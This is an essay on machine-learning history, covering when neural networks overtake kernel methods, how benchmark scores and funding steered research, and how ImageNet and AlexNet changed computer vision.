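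Bengio and LeCun acknowledged that parity is a toy problem, and their theorem about straight lines does not exclude a simpler boundary that is nearly as accurate. So they also argued from images. As a letter W moves sideways across the frame, a pixel in the lower half turns from white to black and back four times. Images that combine shapes are harder still for a method that matches whole images. If two small shapes can each appear in any of 1,000 positions, the method needs up to a million templates, whereas a network can use one detector for each shape and apply both at all 1,000 positions.

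Their experiments included NORB, a benchmark of photographs of 50 toys in five categories, such as trucks and four-legged animals. The test set contains different toys from the training set, and the viewing angle and lighting vary. One version has a plain background. In the other, the toys sit slightly off-centre on cluttered backgrounds, and some images contain no toy.

| Dataset | Training examples | SVM with Gaussian kernel, error | Neural network, error |
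|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| NORB, plain background | 24,300 | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| NORB, cluttered background | 291,600 | 43.3% | 7.2% |

The table exaggerates the contrast a little, because the MNIST network was an ordinary one and the NORB networks were convolutional. But plain NORB has less than half as many training examples as MNIST and separates the methods far better, so variety must matter as well as size. Bengio and LeCun also removed the last layer of the network trained on cluttered images and trained a Gaussian SVM on the remaining features. This hybrid had an error of 5.9%, lower than either method alone, because the SVM could draw good boundaries when given learned features.

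NORB had been public since 2004, and these results were in print five years before AlexNet. This is evidence against the explanation that the field only lacked a suitable test. But someone who preferred SVMs could have replied that few people would train one on raw pixels. As Bengio and LeCun themselves say, the popular approach, which they call "defeatism", was to design features by hand for each task and then train an SVM on those. NORB showed that networks were much better at learning from pixels, but not that they were better than an SVM with good hand-made features, which was the comparison most vision researchers cared about.

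### Later theory

Mathematicians have since made the comparison more precise. A simple test case is a target that consists of a single neuron: the right answer depends on one weighted sum of the d inputs, passed through a bend. If the inputs spread out evenly in all directions, a network can learn this target from roughly d log d examples. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that a large class of kernels does far worse. With a number of examples between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), such a kernel can learn only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express, and the rest of the error remains. For d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, d log d is about 5,200. To get beyond the quadratic part, the kernel needs something like d³ examples, or 480 million. (These figures ignore constants.)

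It then becomes hard to explain why kernels do so well on MNIST. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, suggest that real images do not spread out evenly. Most of their variation is in coarse patterns of light and dark, which are also the patterns that determine the label. In their model the label depends on d₀ directions, in which the data vary r times as much as in the others. A kernel then behaves as if the inputs had only

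d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

dimensions. With d = 784, d₀ = 20 and r = 5, d_eff is about 31, so learning the quadratic part of the target takes on the order of 1,000 examples instead of 600,000.

They tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing. On the original images, a network with one hidden layer, its random-feature counterpart and exact kernels had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of all the images, which makes the irrelevant directions vary more. The kernels' accuracy fell quickly, and the network's fell much less. The exact kernels lost accuracy as well as the approximations, so limited computing power can't explain the difference. Because the number of training images stayed the same, this is the cleanest evidence that a ranking can depend on what the data are like, even when the amount of data is fixed.

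Other theorems concern depth. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) shows that a deep network can learn certain layered targets from a number of examples polynomial in the input dimension d, while every kernel method needs more than polynomially many. But the bound for kernels applies only if the number of layers is at most one hundredth of log log d. Taken literally, even two layers would require inputs with more dimensions than there are atoms in the universe. The theorem shows that the two methods differ in principle, but it doesn't establish how they compare on photographs.

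All these results also use targets that suit networks. Bengio and LeCun themselves cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that every learning method does badly on some data. Theory can establish that networks need far fewer examples on some tasks, but it takes experiments to find out whether vision and speech are among them.

### Crossovers elsewhere

Such reversals also occur with methods other than kernels and networks, and researchers knew of one by 2001. *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (Banko and Brill, 2001) studied programs that choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so it can serve as training data without hand labelling. Banko and Brill used up to a billion words of training text, whereas earlier work on the task had used less than a million.

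Their simplest program looked up which word had most often appeared between the same two neighbours. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, reports that this program was among the best when trained on a million words and the worst when trained on a billion. They had "no reason to believe" that comparisons made on a million words would hold on larger collections. The amount of data also mattered more than the method, since the worst program trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on a million.

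The companion paper also shows how the scale of a learning curve can mislead readers. On a graph with evenly spaced word counts, accuracy seemed to level off before a million words, which suggested that more data was hardly worth collecting. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the amount of text by ten, accuracy kept rising steadily up to a billion words.

Banko and Brill then examined a sample of the errors that one program still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the program had not seen the informative word in training, so more text might help. In 42%, the nearby words did not settle the answer, and more text would not help unless the program also used better features. The first group corresponds roughly to the part of the learning-curve formula that shrinks as data grow, and the second to the permanent part. A reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't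 always yield reliable estimates*, found that even a billion words do not give stable frequency estimates for some words. How much data counts as "large" therefore depends on how rare the relevant cases are.

In computer vision, ImageNet later proved too small to show the advantage of the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into patches and processed them with a transformer, a type of network developed for text. A vision transformer lacks most of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images and has to learn them from data. Trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, without strong measures against overfitting, it was a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. After training on Google's internal collection of 303 million images, the largest transformer reached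 88.55% on ImageNet's test images, against 87.54% for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. The transformer also took about a quarter of the computing time to train.

Larger models likewise needed more data to outperform smaller ones. When trained on ImageNet alone, the transformer with 307 million weights did worse than the one with 86 million. With 14 million training images they were about equal, and the full benefit of the larger models appeared only with 303 million. These comparisons all used ImageNet's test and differed only in the training data. A benchmark can therefore show the advantage of a method that needs a lot of data if researchers may also train on data from outside the benchmark. The 1990s benchmarks usually came with a fixed training set, and most UCI tasks had no larger supply of examples.

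How methods compare can also depend on computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the networks previously common for text. To predict text equally well, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer at a modest level of performance and 29 times as much at a higher one. Extrapolating, they estimate about 77 times as much at the scale of 2017. Most other improvements they tested, such as changes to how a transformer encodes word order, gave less than a twofold gain, and their combined benefit stayed about the same as models grew.

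Their largest models had only 29 million weights, and they caution that LSTMs might scale better with more careful tuning. The transformer was ahead at every size they measured, so the result is not a crossover. A small experiment would have picked the right method but underestimated its lead. Gundlach and colleagues do raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale and better at large scale. Researchers with small budgets would discard such algorithms, and the vision transformer was nearly one of them.

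Forecasting models often ignore how a method's benefit changes with scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on computing power, though it notes that an innovation might cut the computing power needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a very large one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding that algorithmic progress has favoured large scale, but suggests that researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were scaling up their computers and looking for algorithms to match. By the same logic, researchers who worked with a few hundred examples in the 1990s would have refined the methods that do well on datasets of that size. That would have made those methods harder to beat on small datasets, and moved the crossover to larger amounts of data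 than most of these researchers had.

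## How benchmark scores direct research effort

One plausible way that low benchmark scores lead to neglect is by making work on a method harder to publish. If reviewers prefer papers that beat the best earlier result, a method that trails on the standard benchmark gets fewer papers into the main conferences. Its supporters then find it harder to win grants and jobs, and students pick other topics. With fewer people working on it, the method gets worse software and less tuning, so it does worse on the next benchmark than it otherwise would. A small early disadvantage, perhaps due to luck or a small training set, could grow in this way.

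*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces how benchmark scores gained their influence over AI research. Koch and Peterson read archives and old editorials and interviewed 45 people, including officials who had introduced formal testing at DARPA, the US military's research agency. They also searched 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues, for keywords for five approaches, and estimated how quickly papers on each approach appeared.

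### DARPA's speech contests

Until the 1980s DARPA gave a few universities large AI grants with few conditions. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, one way to assess progress was to watch how nervous the speakers were at meetings. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed contests instead. Teams would run their programs on data they had not seen, the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne built a programme on this idea. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) write that no other sort of programme could have got funding in America at the time. According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), the contests began as a safeguard against fraud.

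The first contest, in 1987, was to transcribe spoken sentences. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as produced by a sequence of unseen states and learns from recordings how likely each state is to follow another. Such models had existed since the 1960s, but linguists had derided them as "dumb engineering". Koch and Peterson report that BBN's model won narrowly in 1987 and decisively the following year, when five more teams took part.

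The official records make the 1987 result look less clear. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* shows that the two teams transcribed different sets of 100 sentences and could each use their own scoring software. BBN's system adapted to particular voices and was tested on four speakers, whom the organisers had chosen partly because 600 training sentences were available from each. Carnegie Mellon's system had the harder task of working for any voice, and was tested on ten speakers. A narrow win under these conditions is weak evidence about whether statistics or rules work better.

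*Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) describes a single set of 300 sentences from 12 speakers for testing both kinds of system, along with standard scoring software.

An earlier numerical target had not been enough to change the field. In 1971 DARPA gave researchers five years to build a system that could handle a 1,000-word vocabulary with under 10% errors of meaning. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) reports that Harpy, which used an approach based on hidden Markov models, surpassed the goals in time. Yet a rule-based system was still a serious rival in 1987. The later contests may have had more effect because they recurred, compared rivals directly and decided who got funding.

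The benchmark helped hidden Markov models when they were unfashionable. Experts had rejected them on principle, but supporters could argue from a score, which didn't depend on the experts' approval.

### From learning curves to tables

Contests spread from speech to language, information retrieval and computer vision. According to Koch and Peterson, papers over time came to need a record score instead of theoretical novelty to be accepted at the major venues, although a record did not guarantee acceptance.

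Researchers also changed how they presented results. Pat Langley, the first editor of the field's first journal, had asked for theoretical and psychological evaluation as well as experiments, and early papers often included learning curves. Tables with one accuracy figure per method have since largely replaced these curves, leaving out the information a reader would need to predict a crossover. In the earlier example of two methods that tie at about 400 training examples, a table for 100 examples would not show that the method with the higher error was improving faster.

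Learning curves might not have kept researchers from neglecting neural networks. Koch and Peterson think the curves favored methods that learn from few examples, and a reader who cared about that would have chosen the kernel method anyway. A curve for the Iris dataset also ends at 150 flowers, far too few to show how a method performs with a million examples.

Koch and Peterson also argue that scores affect careers. If a paper's importance depends on a record score, the safest choice for a young researcher is to slightly improve the current top-scoring method. Scores presumably influence hiring too, but this is the least well supported part of the argument, because the evidence comes from papers and interviews, not hiring records.

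### Several families at once

Benchmarks do not always push researchers towards the leading method. Koch and Peterson found that several families of models coexisted around 2000, even though support vector machines (SVMs) were the leading method. Decision trees and Bayesian networks, which represent how variables depend on one another, were in fashion in the 1980s and early 1990s. SVMs followed in the mid-1990s, and a newer kind of Bayesian model competed with them in the 2000s. Neural networks lost popularity but remained a competitor throughout. With the data and computers of the time, each family was reasonably accurate, so researchers could not choose between them on scores alone. Langley told Koch and Peterson that fashions depended on theoretical appeal, performance and hype.

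Benchmarks also kept the field open to different methods. Researchers could take each other's results seriously without first agreeing on a theory of intelligence, and they would consider any method that scored well enough. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* is even more favourable, and counts the success of deep learning as a triumph for benchmarking.

The narrowing came later, when papers on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) surged in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet competition. Publication rates for other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a preprint about the same history, adds that the process reinforced itself because deep networks are hard to interpret, which made it more difficult to judge papers by anything except their scores.

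This pattern suggests that benchmarks concentrate effort when they show clear differences between methods, and that fashion has more influence when they don't. This explanation fits the near ties on UCI datasets better than the idea that low scores drove researchers away from networks. But the publication data start six years after the first speech contest, so they can't show what the contests changed. They also don't show why researchers published what they did, and cheap graphics processors and large datasets became available at about the same time as the surge.

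### Which tasks are in the benchmark

Many benchmarks combine several tasks, and the choice of tasks can change which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) recalculated the ranking of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tasks that test language understanding, for every possible selection of tasks. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 possible selections of four tasks, and those selections produced almost 60 different orderings of the top three.

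They found similar disagreement on a benchmark of 19 image tasks, where they compared the ranking of 32 models on each task with the overall ranking. The correlation averaged about 0.6, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and was negative on some tasks. On Long Range Arena, which tests models on long inputs, the model with the best overall score did not come first on any of the five tasks they examined separately.

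These results are weaker evidence about broad research directions than they may seem. Many of the SuperGLUE models were transformer variants, and similar models probably get similar scores, so small changes can reorder them. A ranking of such models can be unstable even if transformers would beat some other family on every selection of tasks.

Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have put more effort into convolutional networks for language if GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, had contained different but equally reasonable tasks. Seven of its eight tasks involve working out how two or more pieces of text relate to each other. This suits one family of models, transformers, which can compare each word of one text directly with each word of the other. Dehghani and colleagues did not test their suggestion, but GLUE was hard to avoid. They checked papers with more than 500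 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them used it.

Reviewers help keep such a benchmark in place. Dehghani and colleagues write that nearly every machine-learning researcher will at some point be told that a method lacks results on a certain dataset or falls short of the record there. In 2020 EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference, told its reviewers that missing the record was not a valid reason to reject a paper, presumably because reviewers had been using that reason.

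The lack of a standard benchmark also causes problems. Researchers who build recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, have no agreed test. They split the same datasets in different ways and measure success differently, and in one case changing the measure reversed the ranking of the same methods. With this much choice, researchers tend to find an experiment that suits their model, perhaps without realising it.

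### "Neural networks" in the title

Malik's inside joke that "neural networks" in a title hurt a paper's chances at NIPS has some basis in fact. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by the Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reports that the conference's organisers pointed out in 2000 that the phrase in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance. "Support vector machines", "Bayesian networks" and "variational methods" (a family of techniques for approximating probabilities) correlated positively.

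Simard and colleagues give no figures, and the correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced. NIPS had "neural" in its name, so it may have attracted many routine papers about neural networks. Reviewers may also have wanted new ideas, and neural networks were no longer new by 2000. The remark is decent evidence that papers about neural networks did badly at NIPS, but it doesn't show that benchmark scores were the cause.

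The rest of the paper suggests that benchmark scores were not the main reason researchers had left neural networks. Simard and colleagues reported a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.4% on MNIST, the best result they knew of. The best SVM in their comparison had 0.6%. Researchers who followed MNIST scores would have had a reason to return to neural networks nine years before AlexNet.

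The lead was only about 20 digits out of 10,000, and it came as much from the training data as from the network. The researchers had added copies of the digits with elastic distortions, which imitate the irregular movements of a hand. With simpler distortions, such as shifts and rotations, their network had the same 0.6% error rate as the SVM. They listed no SVM trained with elastic distortions, so the result could fairly be called a tie.

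They themselves attributed the slowdown in neural-network research to a perception that training a network required "arcane black magic". They believed convolutional networks were especially unpopular with engineers because these networks were complicated to program, so they published a simple recipe that left out several techniques others considered necessary. This supports the part of the path that concerns tools, but here the difficulty came before any low score.

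Theory carried weight with reviewers too. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received a prize at the same conference, since renamed NeurIPS, for introducing random features ten years earlier. In their speech, which Koch and Peterson describe, they recalled that the "NeurIPS rigor police" had kept them honest about their mathematical guarantees in 2007, and they compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that sticking to methods because they have a theory, when others work better, is like searching for lost keys under a street light. His complaint fits the SVM years at least as well as the small-benchmark explanation does.

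### Machine translation and tuned baselines

A new method usually has to compete with one that people have spent years improving. Suppose ten years of tuning adds ten points to any method's score. A new method that would be four points better than the old one with equal tuning then starts six points behind, so its advantage will show only if someone keeps working on it while it scores lower.

Benchmark scores may have directed research effort in machine translation. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that neural approaches existed by 1997, but statistical systems stayed dominant until about 2014. Statistical systems learn from translated texts how words and phrases correspond, and they benefited from well-developed software and years of tuning. Neural systems began to win on benchmarks only once data, computers and training methods had improved enough for them to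 compete quickly.

The delay of about 17 years has two possible explanations. The neural systems of 1997 may simply have been worse, in which case the benchmarks ranked them correctly for their time. Or they may have been close to competitive and lacked only the attention that statistical systems received. The dates alone don't show which explanation is right. A fair test would give both methods the same data, computing power and tuning effort, conditions that researchers largely stop providing once their field has a favourite method. Tuning can decide the result, as batch normalisation did in the kernel experiments on small sets of photographs.

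Later entrants face a further disadvantage because researchers develop tricks for a particular benchmark over time. Dehghani and colleagues note that researchers working on GLUE, for example, learned to train a model on one of the larger tasks before moving to certain smaller ones. A new kind of model that can't use such tricks gets a lower score, even if it would do as well on text outside the benchmark.

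### Who paid for neural networks

DARPA commissioned a study of neural networks in 1987 and started a research programme in 1988, which ran for eight years. Alspector and Dietterich write that the programme's evaluations showed the "clear superiority" of networks for recognising speech, military targets and sonar signals. They give no scores, and DARPA supported their article, so the claim needs some caution. Funding declined in the mid-1990s even though, if they are right, networks had done well in tests. Alspector and Dietterich attribute the popularity of SVMs and similar methods to better theoretical foundations.

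When funding was scarce, the Canadian research institute CIFAR became an important backer. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded it to start its Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme (CIFAR, 2024), which Hinton directed until 2013, according to CIFAR's profile *Geoffrey Hinton*. Companies also paid for some of the work, including that of Simard and colleagues at Microsoft. DARPA resumed funding in 2009 with a Deep Learning programme, three years before AlexNet.

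CIFAR and DARPA made these commitments while SVMs were more popular, so they were not just following the field. With their support, neural networks kept enough money and people to continue despite losing prestige and many researchers, so any neglect caused by benchmark scores was only partial. A direction without such backers might disappear before anyone builds the test that would favour it, and historians would have little reason to write about it.

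### What neglect tells an observer

Suppose an outsider notices that most researchers ignore a certain direction. Whether this is a sign that the direction is wrong depends on how researchers came to ignore it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the dependence exact:

P(right | neglected) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the outsider's probability that the direction is right, before learning that researchers neglect it. a is the chance that researchers neglect a direction if it is right, and b is the chance that they neglect it if it is wrong.

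If 20 of 100 directions are right, p is 20%. With good tests, researchers might neglect 10% of the right directions and 90% of the wrong ones, which is 2 right and 72 wrong. A neglected direction then has a 2 in 74 chance, or about 3%, of being right. The table repeats the calculation for tests that are almost uninformative, where researchers neglect 60% of the right directions and 70% of the wrong ones, and for tests biased against the right directions, where they neglect 80% and 60%. All these figures are invented.

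| Tests | Right directions neglected, of 20 | Wrong directions neglected, of 80 | Chance that a neglected direction is right | Chance that a popular direction is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | 72 | 3% | 69% |
| Almost uninformative | 12 | 56 | 18% | 25% |
| Biased against right directions | 16 | 48 | 25% | 11% |

When tests are good, neglect is strong evidence against a direction. When they are almost uninformative, neglect lowers the probability that a direction is right only from 20% to 18%. When they are biased, neglect raises that probability to 25%, and a neglected direction is more than twice as likely to be right as a popular one. Biased tests are therefore a reason to look at neglected directions again, but three out of four of those directions are still wrong, and the bias doesn't identify the right ones.

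The rates at which researchers neglect right and wrong directions affect the probability that a neglected direction is right only through their ratio. If the two rates were equal, whether at 5% or 95%, the probability would stay at 20%. The number of researchers who ignore a direction also matters less than one might expect. If a thousand of them all rely on the same benchmark, their choices amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

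The outsider usually doesn't know how good the tests are. An outsider who considered all three cases equally likely would average the rates of neglect, which gives 50% for right directions and about 73% for wrong ones. The probability that a neglected direction is right would then be about 15%. To be more certain, the outsider has to examine the tests.

For neural networks around 2000, the second row of the table is probably the closest, given the near ties on UCI data and MNIST. Neglect should therefore have made an outsider only slightly more doubtful about networks. In an interview quoted by Deep Dojo, Hinton said of networks that he, Bengio and LeCun "all knew they were ultimately going to be the answer". They were right, but their confidence would not have helped an outsider much either, because the supporters of many failed ideas have been just as sure.

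## What ImageNet tested and what the 2012 result showed

ImageNet was far larger than earlier image benchmarks, though not by every measure. The table compares the data for its 2012 contest with three earlier datasets, counting all training and test images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Images per class, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | about 9,000 | 101 | about 90 |
| PASCAL VOC 2012 | 21,738 | 20 | about 1,100 |
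| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 6,000 |
| ImageNet contest, 2012 | 1,431,167 | 1,000 | about 1,400 |

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' account of the contest, reports that researchers commonly trained on only 15 to 30 images from each Caltech-101 class. ImageNet had slightly more images per class than PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest that began in 2005, and a quarter as many as CIFAR-10.

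CIFAR-10's images are 32 by 32 pixels, while ImageNet's average about 400 by 350. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, a hundred times as many as CIFAR-10. A network can learn from all of them at once because its early layers learn features, such as edges, that help it recognise both dogs and teapots. The datasets can be roughly compared by the information in their training labels. Picking one of 10 classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, and picking one of 1,000 takes about 10 bits. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels therefore hold about 170,000 bits, and ImageNet's 1.28 million hold about 13 million.

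An even larger collection, TinyImages, already existed. Its makers had gathered 80 million pictures by typing dictionary words into search engines. But Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) estimated in *ImageNet* that 10 to 25% of the images in a typical TinyImages category were correct. A program scored against such labels would often lose marks for right answers. CIFAR-10 is a small, cleaned-up part of TinyImages.

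### Building the dataset

The computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li had built Caltech-101 as a doctoral student and noticed that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training data. She also knew of an estimate that people recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object. When she moved to Princeton in 2007, her office was next to that of the linguist Christiane Fellbaum (Schwarz, 2025, *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind unlocked*). Fellbaum had spent 20 years on WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, with "husky" under "working dog" and "working dog" under "dog". Li decided to collect photographs for most of WordNet's nouns, with 500 to 1,000 for each.

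Her group first searched the web for each noun. Search engines returned at most about a thousand images per query, and only about 10% of the results were right. The group therefore varied the queries, for example by searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate images per category on average.

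People then had to check the candidate images. According to Understanding AI, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. They turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Each worker saw a set of images with a definition and marked the ones that contained the object. According to ImageNet's 2017 slides, 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part.

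Workers made mistakes and disagreed, so several of them judged each image. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Deng and colleagues had at least ten people vote on a first sample of images, and used the results to estimate how far they could trust fewer votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that an image really showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A third vote in favour raised the figure for Burmese cats only to 90%. The system collected votes until the estimate passed a set threshold.

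A separate group of people checked a sample of categories and found that 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels, also about 0.3%. Errors at this rate could affect a comparison between two nearly equal methods, but not one with a ten-point gap.

### Why colleagues doubted it

A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Some colleagues thought the algorithms of the day would not benefit from so many images, and others saw no scientific interest in the project. "Prestige comes from building models", Olga Russakovsky, who joined the project as a graduate student, told Schwarz. Deng recalls that computer scientists were then mostly interested in data for indexing and searching the web. The group presented ImageNet at a major vision conference in 2009, in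 a poster session instead of a talk.

The doubts about algorithms were reasonable, since nobody had shown that the leading methods could use a million images well. Li's group was not building the dataset for neural networks. Deng and colleagues used nearest-neighbour methods for the object-recognition experiment in their 2009 paper. Clean images worked better than raw search results, and full-resolution images analysed with hand-designed features did much better than images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The group's lack of interest in neural networks later made the benchmark more credible, because nobody could suspect its makers of choosing images to help Hinton.

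### The contest and its score

Li's group started a yearly contest in 2010 to get people to use the data. They chose 1,000 categories and collected new photographs for the test. Teams received about 1.2 million labelled training images, then submitted their programs' answers for at least 100,000 test images whose labels they had not seen. The organisers published the 2010 test labels afterwards but kept the later ones secret. Until 2014 they barred teams from training on other data.

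Each test image has one official label, even if it shows several things. A photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program has no way to know which of the two the label names. The contest therefore let a program name up to five categories per image and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched. The top-5 error is the share of images on which all five are wrong:

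top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here N is the number of test images, and dᵢⱼ is 0 if the program's j-th answer for image i matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. Guessing five of the 1,000 categories at random would give an error of 99.5%.

In the first two years, the organisers also calculated the error on each program's first answer alone, and a third score that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. The teams ranked in the same order on all three measures, whereas the ranking of recommender systems sometimes depends on the measure used.

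### The winners of 2010 and 2011

Eleven teams entered in 2010. A team from the electronics company NEC and two universities won with a top-5 error of 28.2%, and Xerox's European research centre came second with 33.6%. Only four entered in 2011, when Xerox won with 25.8%. Li wrote in her memoir that she began to wonder whether ImageNet was "too much for most algorithms to handle".

Both winning programs used SVMs, but most of the work went into converting each photograph's pixels into the numbers that the SVM took as input. NEC's program described small patches of a photograph with two kinds of hand-designed features. One of them, SIFT, records the directions of the edges around a point. The program then combined the patch descriptions into a long list of numbers for the whole image. Xerox's program used Fisher vectors, which record how the patches in one image differ from those in photographs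 generally.

Xerox's SVMs were also linear, so they measured the similarity of two images as the sum of the products of their features, k(u, v) = Σⱼ uⱼvⱼ. Nearly all the system's information about images was in the features that people had designed. The contest therefore showed how well programs could do with the best hand-made features, rather than repeating the UCI comparison between neural networks and Gaussian kernels. A comparison with such features had been missing from NORB, the benchmark of photographed toys on which networks had beaten an SVM trained on raw pixels.

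### How AlexNet works

The 2012 winner, AlexNet, came from Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever at the University of Toronto. Krizhevsky first wrote fast neural-network software for CIFAR-10, a dataset he had helped create. Schmidt says in the lecture *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that the results were good enough for the team to scale the approach up, and that Krizhevsky then tuned the network on ImageNet for a year. CIFAR-10 was useful for developing the method that convinced vision researchers, although results on such a small benchmark couldn't have convinced them.

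AlexNet takes the red, green and blue values of the pixels as input and passes them through eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five layers are convolutional, like those of LeNet. In the last three, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer has 1,000 outputs, one for each category.

The network has 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as a digit-reading network that LeCun described in 1998. More than nine-tenths of them are in the last three layers. The first of these layers connects 9,216 inputs to 4,096 units, which takes about 38 million weights. With so many weights and only 1.28 million training images, the network could easily have memorised the training set instead of learning patterns that apply to new images.

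Several techniques made it trainable:

- **Rectified units.** Each unit outputs max(0, x), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs. Many earlier networks used an S-shaped function whose slope is at most 1/4. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes from layer to layer, so after seven layers the slopes alone could shrink the signal to (1/4)⁷, or 0.00006 of its size, and the first layers would hardly learn. A rectified unit has a slope of 1 whenever its input is positive.
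- **Dropout.** At each training step, the program switches off a random half of the units in two of the large layers. A unit then can't rely on particular other units being there, which makes memorising harder. All the units are active when the network is tested.
- **Data augmentation.** The program trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs, and slightly changed their colours. This adds the knowledge that a cat facing left is still a cat, much as distorted copies of digits did for MNIST.
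- **Two graphics cards.** One card did not have enough memory for the network, so the team put half of the units on each of two Nvidia cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers.

Schmidt says each of AlexNet's ingredients improved accuracy by zero to two percentage points. No single ingredient accounts for AlexNet's winning margin, and the basic design dates from the 1980s.

### The scores

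People usually give AlexNet's result as a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, but the 15.3% comes from an entry that used extra training data. The table lists the versions separately.

| Entry in 2012 | Top-5 error |
|---|---|
| Seven networks averaged, two of them first trained on a larger part of ImageNet | 15.3% |
| Five networks averaged, contest data only | 16.4% |
| One network, contest data only | 18.2% |
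| University of Tokyo, Fisher vectors and linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| University of Oxford, Fisher vectors and a linear SVM | 27.0% |
| Xerox and partners | 27.1% |

The fair comparison is between 16.4% and 26.2%, a lead of 9.8 points, because both teams used only the data the rules allowed for those results. Even a single network was 8 points ahead. The extra data improved the result by only 1.1 points, so it hardly affects the conclusion.

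With 100,000 test images, luck can't explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up. Russakovsky and colleagues redrew the test images at random, with repeats, at least 20,000 times and recalculated the scores each time. This gave 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0 to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7 to 26.7% for the runner-up. On a typical UCI dataset, the gap between two good methods was often smaller than the standard error.

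The other methods had also stopped, or nearly stopped, improving. The best of them in 2012 scored slightly worse than the 2011 winner. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. The 2012 scores can still be compared with each other, because all the teams that year were tested on the same categories.

AlexNet also won the contest's second task, naming an object and drawing a box around it, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for Oxford. Russakovsky and colleagues nevertheless consider its method for placing the box weaker than its rivals'.

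The result shows that a large network could learn better features from 1.28 million photographs than vision researchers had designed by hand. It is less direct evidence about kernels, since the runner-up's classifier was not an SVM. It also doesn't show that only a network could have reached 16.4%. Schmidt notes that in 2020 a system based on wavelets, a tool from signal processing, was 6 percentage points more accurate than AlexNet. By then convolutional networks had improved by 32 points. Perhaps wavelets would have done better if as many people had worked on them as on convolutional networks, but he reports that researchers spent several years on wavelets and kernels, and he knew of no published kernel result on ImageNet.

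### Why this result persuaded sceptics

Earlier successes of neural networks had changed few minds in computer vision. Malik writes that his colleagues saw MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets". The networks' 0.2-point lead on MNIST in 2003 was also too small to make anyone reconsider. Networks won by large margins on NORB, but the researchers who favoured them had run the competing SVMs themselves.

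The ImageNet contest was much harder to dismiss. It followed the format of PASCAL VOC, which vision researchers already trusted, and the PASCAL VOC organisers helped run it from 2010 to 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues thank Malik for his advice, along with Andrew Zisserman, whose Oxford group came third in 2012. Several leading groups had entered their own best systems and lost by about ten points, so they could not object that someone had used their methods badly.

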